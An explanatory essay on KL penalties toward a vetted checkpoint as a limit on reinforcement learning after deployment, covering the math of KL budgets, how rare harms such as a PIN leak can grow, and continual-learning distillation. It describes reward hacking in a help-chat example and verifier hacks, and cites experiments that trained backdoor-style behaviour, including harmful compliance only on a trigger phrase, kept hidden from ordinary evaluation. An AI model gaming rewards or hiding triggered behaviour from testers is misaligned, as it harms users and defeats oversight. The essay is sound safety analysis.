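# KL Penalties Toward a Vetted Checkpoint as a Limit on Reinforcement Learning After Deployment

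## Online learning after deployment and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by giving its actions a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the system to favor actions that scored well. AI developers usually do this before release. In online learning after deployment, training continues while people use the model, with rewards drawn from that use. A KL penalty is one proposed way to limit how far this training changes the model's behavior. It subtracts from the reward an amount that grows as the behavior moves away from that of a frozen earlier copy. For safety, the natural choice is the copy that the developer tested and approved.

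The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence for a language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because of the freeze, evaluators test the same model that users later get, and their results hold until the next version. The article then imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passed its tests, including one on refusing to write malware. Over the following months, users push back on refusals, many of them annoyed developers trying to get work done. The updates make CodeBot more likely to give way, because doing so tends to please users. The test results eventually no longer describe the model in use, even though nobody attacked it.

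Models can also adapt without changing their weights, through the text of a conversation or through stored memories, as Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. The KL penalty applies to updates that change the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls such updates unbounded if the model can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint (the saved copy of its weights) that was tested before release, and the penalty is an attempt to bound them.

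Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model should keep learning after deployment, rather than stay frozen, wherever the world is too complex for any finite training phase and a usable reward keeps arriving. They cite Lyft, which in 2021 let its ride-matching algorithm learn from live outcomes. Every match moves a driver and so changes the next matching problem, and the system brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Companies already train language models on live use as well. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports new checkpoints of a coding model as often as every five hours. To the objection that a fixed, tested system is safer, Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed systems degrade as the world changes, or need human intervention that carries its own risks. That reply is convincing for driver supply, but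 less so for a refusal to write malware, which does not become outdated in the same way.

### A help chat that learns

For example, a phone company might use a model in its help chat. The model's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply in each situation, meaning the customer's message and whatever came before it. The company wants customers' problems solved, which is the true utility, but its logs don't record this directly. So it trains the model on a proxy reward it can measure, which is whether the customer stays silent for the next 24 hours.

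Silence usually goes with a fixed phone, since a customer whose phone works has no reason to write again. But customers also go quiet after the reply "please call our hotline", because they have given up. If training makes that reply more common, the model is reward hacking, since the proxy reward rises while fewer phones get fixed. Other user signals carry a similar risk. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which trains on the user's next message, warns that follow-ups can reward evasive, misleading or policy-violating answers.

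### What KL divergence measures

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, puts a number on how far a learned policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In a given situation, with $y$ running over the possible replies,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the learned policy and the vetted checkpoint give to each reply. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the learned policy's probability to the checkpoint's, averaged over the learned policy's replies. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

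Suppose the vetted help chat answers the question 90% of the time and points to the hotline 10% of the time, and that after some weeks of updates the split is 50–50. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

Averaging over the reference's replies instead gives the forward KL,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

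The two directions differ more in extreme cases. If the learned policy always points to the hotline, its KL from the reference is only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, but the forward KL is infinite because the policy never gives a reply that the reference often gives. If the learned policy instead starts to give a reply that has probability zero under the reference, its KL from the reference is infinite, while the forward KL can stay small. A penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ therefore mainly limits new behavior, while a forward penalty mainly limits the loss of existing behavior. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that most language-model training penalizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which this literature calls "reverse KL", and that the forward direction is closer to distillation, where one model learns to copy another. Below, "KL"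 without a qualifier means KL from the learned policy to the reference.

In practice the KL penalty is rarely infinite, because a language model normally gives every string of text some nonzero probability. The penalty therefore discourages strange outputs without forbidding them.

### The objective and its optimum

With the penalty in place, training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

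where $r$ is the proxy reward. The coefficient $\beta$ is a price, in units of reward per nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe it as setting how much reward it takes to justify departing from the reference by a certain distance.

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Write both terms as one sum:

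$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one. Let $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be its sum, and divide by it to get a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

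Since $\beta\ln Z$ does not depend on $\pi$ and a KL divergence is never negative, $J$ is largest exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. The probability of each reply under $\pi^*$ is its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, rescaled so that the total is one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) calls this the exponential tilt.

If 60% of customers in the help chat stay silent after a real answer and 80% after the hotline reply, the proxy reward averages 0.2 higher for the hotline reply. The tilt multiplies the odds of the hotline reply, originally 1 to 9, by $e^{0.2/\beta}$.

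| β | Hotline replies at the optimum | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.002 nats |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.41 nats |
| 0.02 | 99.96% | 2.30 nats |

With a large $\beta$ the policy barely moves, whatever the reward, while with a small one it puts nearly all its probability on the best-rewarded reply among those the reference gives at all. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ enters the formula, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring outputs, and Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward. They interpret the tilt as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

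In that reading, the proxy reward is the evidence. The formula does not include whether the phone works, so the penalty slows the growth of hotline replies exactly as it would slow the growth of good answers with the same reward advantage.

### Penalty, update cap and budget

Discussions of "KL regularization" conflate three methods that behave quite differently over months of learning. These are a penalty toward a fixed reference (as in the objective above), a cap on the size of each update, and a hard limit on total divergence.

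*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known update cap, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Each round gathers data with the current policy and then improves the policy on that data. With the common setting of 0.2, the objective gives no credit for pushing an action's probability above 1.2 times or below 0.8 times its value at the start of the round. In the next round, the limits are set relative to the updated policy. This clipping is meant to keep training stable. On seven simulated robot tasks, runs with clipping averaged a normalized score of 0.82, against −0.39 for runs with no limit.

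The same paper also tests a KL penalty between successive policies. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that such a penalty can have exactly the same gradient as the clipped version, with a coefficient that varies from sample to sample. Neither the penalty nor the clipping ties the policy to a fixed reference.

A policy's KL divergence from its starting point can grow faster than the sum of its individual updates. Suppose a policy picks a steering angle from a bell curve of constant width. KL then grows with the square of the distance that the center has moved, so ten updates of 0.02 nats each, all in the same direction, leave the policy 2 nats from the start, although the updates sum to only 0.2 nats.

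A reference penalty weakens in a similar way if the developer keeps replacing the reference with the latest policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the optimum after $i$ such rounds is the one for the original reference with $\beta/i$ in place of $\beta$, because each round reweights the policy by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. In the help chat, fifty rounds at the cautious $\beta = 1$ lead to 99.96% hotline replies. This result assumes that each round reaches its exact optimum, which real training does not. In the paper's summarization experiments, resetting the reference did better than any weaker fixed penalty, which Ackermann and colleagues attribute to the path that training takes. Still, the formula indicates that repeated resets will keep weakening the penalty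 in a deployed system that learns indefinitely.

With a KL budget, training maximizes reward subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le B$. When the cap binds, the optimum is again an exponential tilt, with $\beta$ set so that the KL equals $B$. A budget and a penalty behave differently when rewards change. With a fixed penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the help chat settles at 45% hotline replies and 0.41 nats. If the proxy's preference for the hotline then grows from 0.2 to 0.5, the share rises to 94% and the KL to almost 2 nats. A budget of 0.41 nats would have held the share at 45%. Under a penalty, a large enough reward error can cause any amount of drift that the reference does not rule out.

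Some systems fall in between. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the first work to apply this kind of training to language models, set a target KL and used a controller to keep the KL near it. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the controller raises $\beta$ when KL is above the target and lowers it when KL is below, by at most 2% per step. Lambert also reports that several 2026 recipes for training tool-using agents have dropped the reference penalty, and that the field now focuses on limiting drift from the policy that generated the training samples. That approach is closer to an update cap and doesn't hold the model near a fixed reference.

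### Tokens and whole episodes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so there are two natural places to measure KL: at each token, or over the whole episode, meaning a complete reply or task. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text so far. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the texts that the learned policy writes gives

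$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{episode}} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states the general identity, the chain rule for KL. In a longer task, replies from users or tools add nothing to the sum, because they have the same probability after a given history whichever policy produced it.

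An average KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand-token episode, so a developer who reports a "small KL" needs to specify whether it is measured per token or per episode.

To measure KL during training, a program samples text from the current model, scores it under both that model and the vetted checkpoint, and subtracts the log-probabilities. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects and papers try to turn this measurement into a penalty by simply differentiating the sampled estimate. For the simplest estimator, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty does not, on average, move the model toward the checkpoint. In a small test problem, KL rose over time even though the method was meant to minimize it. Tang and Munos also show that losses computed token by token miss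 the effect of an early token on divergence later in the text.

### What the brake is for, and what it takes for granted

The penalty originally served two purposes, both largely unrelated to safety testing. In Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues' *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the reward came from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two summaries people prefer. The KL term kept the summarizer's outputs varied. It also kept them close to the kind of text in the reward model's training data, because a high score on text far from that data is weak evidence that people would prefer it.

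Using a vetted checkpoint as the reference gives the KL penalty a second purpose. If behavior stays near the checkpoint that evaluators examined, their findings should still roughly apply. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists "drift bounds" of this kind among possible responses to continual learning, with automatic re-evaluation when a model moves too far, but says that none of its proposals is fully developed. The penalty's older purpose applies less directly here because customer silence, unlike a reward model, has no training data. The company can know how well silence tracked solved problems while the vetted policy was giving the replies, but that knowledge becomes less reliable as the replies change.

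All this assumes that the checkpoint is good. If testers missed that the help chat quotes wrong roaming prices, the KL penalty discourages correcting the error at the same rate as any other change. The same applies to prices that were right at release but changed in March. So the environmental change that Behdin and colleagues emphasize is both an argument for learning after deployment and a point against the penalty.

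It also depends on someone measuring divergence in the situations that matter. The penalty is averaged over the chats the deployed policy receives. If one chat in a thousand comes from a customer trying to reach emergency services, a complete switch to the hotline reply in those chats adds 0.0023 nats to the average, about as much as the harmless-looking two-point shift in the first row of the table. Because all replies come from the same weights, updates from ordinary chats also change the answers to messages that no customer sent in that period, and the measured KL does not include those changes.

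## How much a rare action can grow within a small KL budget

Testers could see the hotline reply because the vetted help chat gave it 10% of the time. Suppose the same model also gives an account PIN to someone who hasn't verified their identity in about one in a million replies. Release tests of ordinary size would miss this. Someone who gets the PIN has no reason to write again, so the proxy reward, 24 hours of silence from the user, favors the reply. We can calculate exactly how common the leak can become under a given KL budget.

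### The bound and why a policy can reach it

Let $p$ be the probability of a leak under the reference policy and $q$ its probability under the learned policy. Each policy can be seen as making two choices: whether to leak, and then which particular reply to give. Splitting the KL divergence along these lines gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\,K_{\text{leak}} + (1-q)\,K_{\text{other}}.$$

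Here $K_{\text{leak}}$ is the KL divergence between the two policies' choices among leaking replies, and $K_{\text{other}}$ is the same divergence for all other replies. Neither can be negative, so a move from $p$ to $q$ requires a KL divergence of at least the sum of the first two terms. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) gives the general form, the data-processing inequality, under which grouping outcomes, or transforming them in any other way, cannot increase the divergence between two distributions.

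A policy reaches this minimum by multiplying the probability of every leaking reply by $q/p$ and that of every other reply by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. This leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged, so the last two terms vanish. A theorem in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) implies that every other policy with the same $q$ has a larger KL divergence. If the leak becomes certain, the minimum is $\ln(1/p)$, and the policy that reaches it is the reference conditioned on leaking, which leaks the PIN in the same words the vetted model would have used on its one-in-a-million occasion.

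Real training may use more KL than the minimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy example with five outputs. Three are acceptable, and the reference gives them probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. A policy that produces only acceptable outputs, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats from the reference. A policy that always produces the first one gets the same reward, but its divergence is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. Dymetman argues that when a network cannot represent the ideal policy exactly, lowering β tends to push it toward a few outputs. The bound therefore describes the most efficient way for a rare action to grow, which is the case to plan for.

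### The numbers for a one-in-a-million act

The middle column below comes from the bound, and the last column from the exponential tilt, which multiplies an act's odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ when its reward is $\Delta$ higher than that of the alternatives.

| Probability of the act, from 1 in 1,000,000 | Minimum KL | Reward advantage needed at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,400 | 0.001 nats | 0.54 |
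| 1 in 100 | 0.082 nats | 0.92 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.06 nats | 1.16 |
| 1 in 2 | 6.2 nats | 1.38 |
| 999 in 1,000 | 13.8 nats | 2.07 |

Increasing the probability of a leak ten-thousandfold, to 1 in 100, gives a KL of 0.082 nats. The shift from 10% to 50% hotline replies gave 0.51 nats, about six times as much. The leak's log-ratio is large, at $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, but KL averages log-ratios over the learned policy's actions, and this policy leaks only 1% of the time. Other divergences give very different values for the same increase. Forward KL is about 0.010 nats, while chi-squared divergence is about 100 because it divides the squared change in probability by the small reference probability.

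Making a one-in-a-million action certain requires a KL divergence of $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$ nats. That is a lot for a single reply, but the required divergence grows only with the logarithm of how rare the action was. For an action with one chance in a trillion, it is 27.6 nats.

The last column shows how abruptly a penalty can fail. With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.92 leaves the leak at 1%, 1.38 raises it to 50% and 2.07 makes it nearly certain. In the help chat, the reward is 1 for silence and 0 otherwise, so the advantage can't exceed 1. If everyone who receives a PIN stays silent and 60% of ordinary customers do, the advantage is 0.4. The leak then settles at about 1 in 18,000 replies with β = 0.1, but at 99.8% with β = 0.02. Rewards with no upper limit lack even this protection, because they allow an advantage of any size.

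### Averages over many conversations

The average KL can be small even when behavior changes completely in a few conversations, as with the customers trying to reach emergency services. Suppose the learned policy always leaks the PIN when someone says they are writing on behalf of a relative in hospital, which happens in 1 of 10,000 conversations, and matches the checkpoint exactly in all others. The KL is 13.8 nats in the hospital conversations and zero elsewhere, so the average is about 0.0014 nats.

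An average KL budget caps the share of all conversations that contain a leak. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the two-outcome formula still holds when average probabilities and average KL replace the individual ones. Leaks in 1 of 10,000 conversations would add only 0.00036 nats to the average KL if spread evenly over all callers, and almost four times as much if concentrated on hospital callers. Both amounts are tiny, though, and the risk to the affected account holders depends on the probability of a leak within hospital conversations, which the average budget does not usefully cap. A budget of 0.001 nats lets the model leak every time a trigger appears, if the trigger occurs in fewer than about 1 in 14,000 conversations.

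A penalty treats rare situations differently than a budget does. It weights both the reward and the KL by how often a situation occurs, so the frequency cancels. If the policy could adjust to each situation separately, its optimum for hospital callers would be the same whether they made up half the traffic or a millionth of it. Rarity is still dangerous because a developer who watches the average KL won't notice a change confined to rare situations.

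### Situations that no training batch contains

That cancellation also assumes that training reaches its optimum in every situation, but actual training computes the penalty on finite batches. With 500 conversations per batch, a trigger that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations is absent from 95% of batches. In those updates, neither the penalty nor the reward includes hospital conversations, so the penalty doesn't directly limit changes in them, and any change comes through the shared weights. For example, training the model to give way to annoyed customers might also make it give way to worried ones. The penalty on ordinary conversations may prevent some of this because it constrains the same weights, but how much depends on how the network generalizes.

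Researchers have deliberately built models that behave this way. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) uses a KL term to confine a hidden behavior to its trigger. Training teaches the behavior directly on prompts with the right trigger. On prompts with a wrong trigger or none, the loss is the KL divergence from the base model, which keeps the answers close to the base model's. Since this training deliberately keeps KL low on ordinary prompts, a low KL on those prompts is hardly evidence that a model has no hidden behavior.

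*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) produced a similar split by using reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-20b, a language model with public weights. At the start, the model gave no harmful answers on the test set, with or without a certain opening phrase. During training, it received each request both with and without the phrase, and was rewarded for complying with harmful requests only when the phrase was present. Midway through, it gave harmful answers to up to a third of requests without the phrase, but by the end this rate was under 1%, compared with 96% with the phrase. Tests without the phrase would have caught the problem midway through training, but probably not afterwards.

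In both experiments, the training data taught the model where to act and where not to. Feedback from a phone company's customers doesn't distinguish the two so clearly. The results show that a model can keep the two behaviors separate, but not how often ordinary feedback would teach it to. If a model behaves differently only on rare, high-stakes occasions, a developer would have to guess what those occasions are, generate artificial examples, and measure KL on them.

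### Capping every decision while the model runs

A cap applied at run time avoids the problem of missing situations. The forum post *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* proposes running an untrusted model alongside a harmless one and mixing their output probabilities. At each step, the system gives the untrusted model as much weight as it can without the mixture's KL from the harmless model exceeding a limit. Because the system computes the KL for whatever situation comes up, a hospital caller gets the same cap as everyone else. The drawback is that the system has to run two models instead of one.

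The bound still applies within each decision, but by the chain rule the KLs of single decisions add up. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) notes that they do so over an agent's whole lifetime. If a task has 1,000 decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful act under the reference, the reference causes harm in about 0.1% of tasks. A cap of 0.001 nats per decision allows harm in about 20% of tasks, while a cap of 0.001 nats on the whole task allows it in about 0.27%. To enforce the whole-task limit, a developer has to make the per-decision cap very small or keep a running total of the KL.

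*To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* judges the resulting limits on catastrophe very weak, and concludes that security measures which hold against a weaker model might not hold against a stronger one. A reader commenting on the post suggests instead letting the untrusted model choose only among the harmless model's most likely actions, those that together make up 98% of its probability. This rule can still allow a deadly action that the harmless model has at most a 1% chance of taking, although the reader claims it never would. If the harmless model spreads its probability evenly over 200 actions, each has a 0.5% chance, and the rule keeps 196 of them. The rule does exclude actions that are much rarer than all the others, which no finite KL budget can do. But if it were applied to single tokens, it would still let a model assemble a harmful message from individually likely words.

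### When a small probability stays small

The bound also gives a real guarantee if the reference rarely takes the action and the budget is small. The table shows the highest probability an action can reach.

| Probability under the reference | Budget 0.00001 nats | Budget 0.001 nats | Budget 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 27 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 122,000 | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 84 |
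| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 636,000 | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 147 |

With a budget of 0.001 nats, making an act a thousand times rarer in the reference, from one in a million to one in a billion, lowers the cap on its probability after training by a factor of only 2.4. Cutting the budget a hundredfold, to 0.00001 nats, lowers the cap about 28-fold for the one-in-a-million act. For acts this rare, the cap depends more on the budget than on how thoroughly testers vetted the checkpoint. If a harm would be tolerable at 1 in 4,400, a budget of 0.001 nats may be enough. If a single occurrence would be a disaster and the model makes millions of decisions a day, none of the entries in the table is low enough.

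The guarantee looks stronger against a rare act becoming the model's usual behavior. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) models the alignment training of a commercial AI system as a KL budget around its default recommendation, and calculates how large the budget must be before a business customer's prompts can overturn that default. Reaching even odds takes 0.51 nats if the default has 90% probability, 1.61 nats at 99% and 2.76 nats at 99.9%. Park concludes that small budgets make strong defaults effectively irreversible. For a one-in-a-million alternative, the same formula gives the 6.2 nats in the earlier table. A budget of 0.1 nats is far too small for the act to reach even odds, but it still lets the probability rise from one in a million to 1 in 84.

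Park points out that useful changes have to fit within the same limits. If the vetted help chat quotes an outdated roaming price 99% of the time, getting it to quote the right one even half the time takes 1.61 nats in those conversations, about twenty times as much as raising PIN leaks to 1 in 100. A KL penalty restricts changes to what a model usually does more than increases in what it almost never does, and safe online learning would need something closer to the reverse.

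### Why the reward record cannot separate good answers from hacks

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study what a KL penalty can guarantee when the reward comes from an imperfect automatic check, called a verifier. The verifier gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. It accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which the paper calls hacks. One example is code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

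Their appendix on regularizers first shows that the penalty limits how far the model can move. Under idealized training that follows the exact gradient, the penalized objective never falls, so a model that starts at the reference stays within $(1-a)/\beta$ nats of it, where $a$ is the share of answers that the verifier accepts at the start. With $a$ = 60% and β = 0.1, the limit is 4 nats. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then bounds the change in the probability of a hack by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At 4 nats this bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out, while the exact bound would let a one-in-a-million hack reach about one in three. At 0.001 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a rise of 2.2 percentage points, about a hundred times more than the exact bound does. Moya and colleagues conclude, in line with the table above, that the hack probability is guaranteed to be small when both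 the reference's hack probability and the KL are small.

The penalty limits the size of a change regardless of its direction. Their Proposition 4.3 proves that no controller can guarantee to make hacks rarer without making correct answers rarer, even if it can correct the training in any way it likes. This holds even when the controller sees the whole training record (prompts, answers, verifier scores and the model's probabilities). The proof takes one way of labeling the accepted answers as correct or hacked and swaps the two labels. The verifier accepts both kinds, so the record is the same under either labeling and the controller makes the same corrections. If those corrections make hacks rarer under the first labeling, they make correct answers rarer under the second.

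A KL penalty is a controller of this kind, because it depends only on the policy and the reference, not on which answers are correct. The appendix applies the same argument to two other penalties. The first discourages steep reward gradients, as in Ackermann and colleagues' work. If the verifier accepts every answer, it makes no correction, no matter how many of them are wrong. The second keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted answers the same as in the reference, so if training has already shifted the model toward the correct one, the penalty undoes that improvement.

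The proposition assumes that the reference stays the same whichever labeling is true. A vetted checkpoint fits this assumption poorly because testers approved it after examining its answers and finding few hacks. That finding rules out the swapped labeling, under which most of its accepted answers would be hacks. Vetting therefore supplies some of the information missing from the impossibility proof, but only for situations the testers examined, and it offers no way to reduce hacks below the checkpoint's level. Moya and colleagues add that removing the obstacle does not by itself produce a guarantee.

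With a yes-or-no reward, the exact optimum of the penalized objective is fairly benign because, for each prompt, it keeps the share of hacks among accepted answers the same as in the reference. Correct answers and hacks earn the same reward, so the optimum multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. But training may not reach that optimum. Moya and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, a digit-replacement task with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. They first trained it on demonstrations split equally between correct answers and hacks. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

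The proposed remedy is to add outside information. Auditors check some accepted answers, and training lowers the probability of the hacks they find, using only the part of the correction that leaves reward growth unchanged. Correctness reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were. The company in the help-chat example could similarly call a sample of silent customers and ask whether their phones work. But auditing a quarter of accepted answers is a lot of work, and for an act that happens once in 4,400 replies, the company would need to make thousands of random calls to find one case.

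### Random drift and directed search

Participants in online AI safety forums have debated using KL budgets to deploy models gradually, starting from a policy known to be safe and allowing a little more divergence at each stage. The main objection is that such a budget works against a random adversary but not an optimizing one. Every safe policy may have an unsafe one nearby, because a change in a small part of a model's behavior can be enough to make it dangerous.

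If random noise shifted the log-probability of each reply independently, a KL of 0.001 nats would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.045. The chance of a PIN leak would then typically change by 4% or 5%, perhaps from 1 in a million to 1.05 in a million. With the same KL, the bound allows a change aimed at the leak to raise that chance more than two hundredfold.

Another remark from the same exchange bears on this objection, although it concerned a separate worry about what happens to a model's concepts during training. Before any training toward goals begins, the model has learned to predict text and acquired most of its concepts, but it has no real goals and is poor at long-term planning. The critic agreed that this was encouraging, but guessed that goal-directed training would most change the concepts that matter for goals, since it puts the most pressure on them.

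Applied to KL budgets, the remark suggests that a model at the start of training has no aims that would lead it to use its budget for sabotage. It is less reassuring about reward errors, because reinforcement learning strengthens rewarded behavior whether or not the model has aims. If leaking a PIN earns more reward than the alternatives, training reinforces the leak just as it would a good answer. However, training can directly reinforce only replies that the model actually produces. If the help chat leaks a PIN in one reply per million, it has to write about a million replies before the first leak is rewarded. That greatly slows reinforcement of the leak in a laboratory, but does little to slow it in a product with a million conversations a day. The description of a model without goals also fits a checkpoint approved for release today less well than it fits the text predictor it began as,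 because the checkpoint has usually been through extensive reinforcement learning already.

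## Distillation penalties in continual learning

Continual learning is the study of systems that learn one task after another. Researchers in this field were already holding a network close to the outputs of an earlier, frozen copy before KL penalties became common in language-model training. They did this to stop networks from losing old skills. A company with a vetted checkpoint has a slightly different goal, and the difference matters most for rare acts such as the PIN leak.

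### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights. Training on a new task changes whichever weights reduce the error on that task, including weights that an earlier task depends on. Nothing in the new data corrects these changes, so performance on the earlier task can collapse, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Forgetting can happen even when the tasks are compatible. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) trained networks on three tasks in simulated 3D worlds. A single network trained on all three together did about as well as three separate networks, so the tasks did not conflict. When a single network was trained on them in turn, with the same total experience, its average scores were 55% to 62% of the separate networks' scores.

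In the help chat, months of training on billing questions could similarly make the model worse at handling stolen phones, even though no customer rewarded worse handling. Unlike reward hacking, forgetting can occur even when the proxy reward has no flaws.

### Learning without Forgetting

The obvious remedy is to mix old training data with the new. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, looked for a method that works when the old data is no longer available. Their networks classify images, and adding a new task takes three steps:

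1. Run the old network on every image of the new task and record the probabilities it gives to the old labels. A photo of a rare bird gets a probability for each of the old categories, even if none of them fits.
2. Add output units for the new labels and train only those, with the rest of the network frozen.
3. Train all the weights to predict the new labels while still reproducing the recorded probabilities.

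Apart from a small term that keeps weights from growing, the loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda_o\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} = -\sum_i y_i'\,\ln \hat y_i', \qquad y_i' = \frac{y_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/T}}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the recorded probability of old label $i$, and $\hat y_i$ is the probability the network gives it now, both softened with a temperature $T$. A higher $T$ gives unlikely labels more weight. Li and Hoiem used $T = 2$, which means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling, so a 90–10 split becomes 75–25. The weight $\lambda_o$ was 1 in most experiments.

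The second term equals the entropy of the recorded probabilities plus $\mathrm{KL}(y'\,\|\,\hat y')$. The entropy is constant because the recorded values don't change during training, so minimizing the term is the same as minimizing the forward KL between the frozen old network and the current one, at temperature $T$. Forward KL mainly limits the loss of existing behavior, which suits a method meant to prevent forgetting.

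The method works well when the new images resemble the old ones. One network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos, and then learned a similar set of objects. Its ImageNet accuracy afterward was 56.2% with the penalty, compared with 55.3% without it and 56.9% with training on old and new data together.

The distillation penalty works less well when the new images are unlike the old ones. When a scene-recognition network learned to tell bird species apart, it lost 3.8 points of scene accuracy with the penalty, 8.4 without it, and 1.5 when training included the old data. After an ImageNet network learned handwritten digits, its ImageNet accuracy was 49.8% with the penalty and 57.0% with the old data. The penalty compares the old and new networks only on the new images, and a network's outputs on digits are a poor guide to how it handles photos of dogs. The weights can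 change a great deal in ways that affect those photos while the outputs on digits stay close to the recorded ones. A KL penalty measured on ordinary phone-company chats can likewise miss changes in how a model responds to hospital callers.

Long sequences of tasks also cause problems. Each time a task arrives, Li and Hoiem record new outputs for all the earlier tasks from the latest network, so the reference moves and errors can build up. In *Progress & Compress*, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) later trained networks on 50 alphabets in sequence. Learning without Forgetting preserved performance on the first alphabet very well for about five tasks and then struggled.

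### Penalizing weights instead of outputs

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, took a different approach called elastic weight consolidation. Their penalty acts on the weights themselves, like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that mattered more to the old task A:

$$\mathcal{L}_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2.$$

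$\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss on the new task B, $\delta_i$ is how far weight $i$ has moved since the end of task A, and $F_i$ is that weight's Fisher information. The Fisher information is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the network's outputs with respect to the weight, so it is large for weights that strongly affect those outputs.

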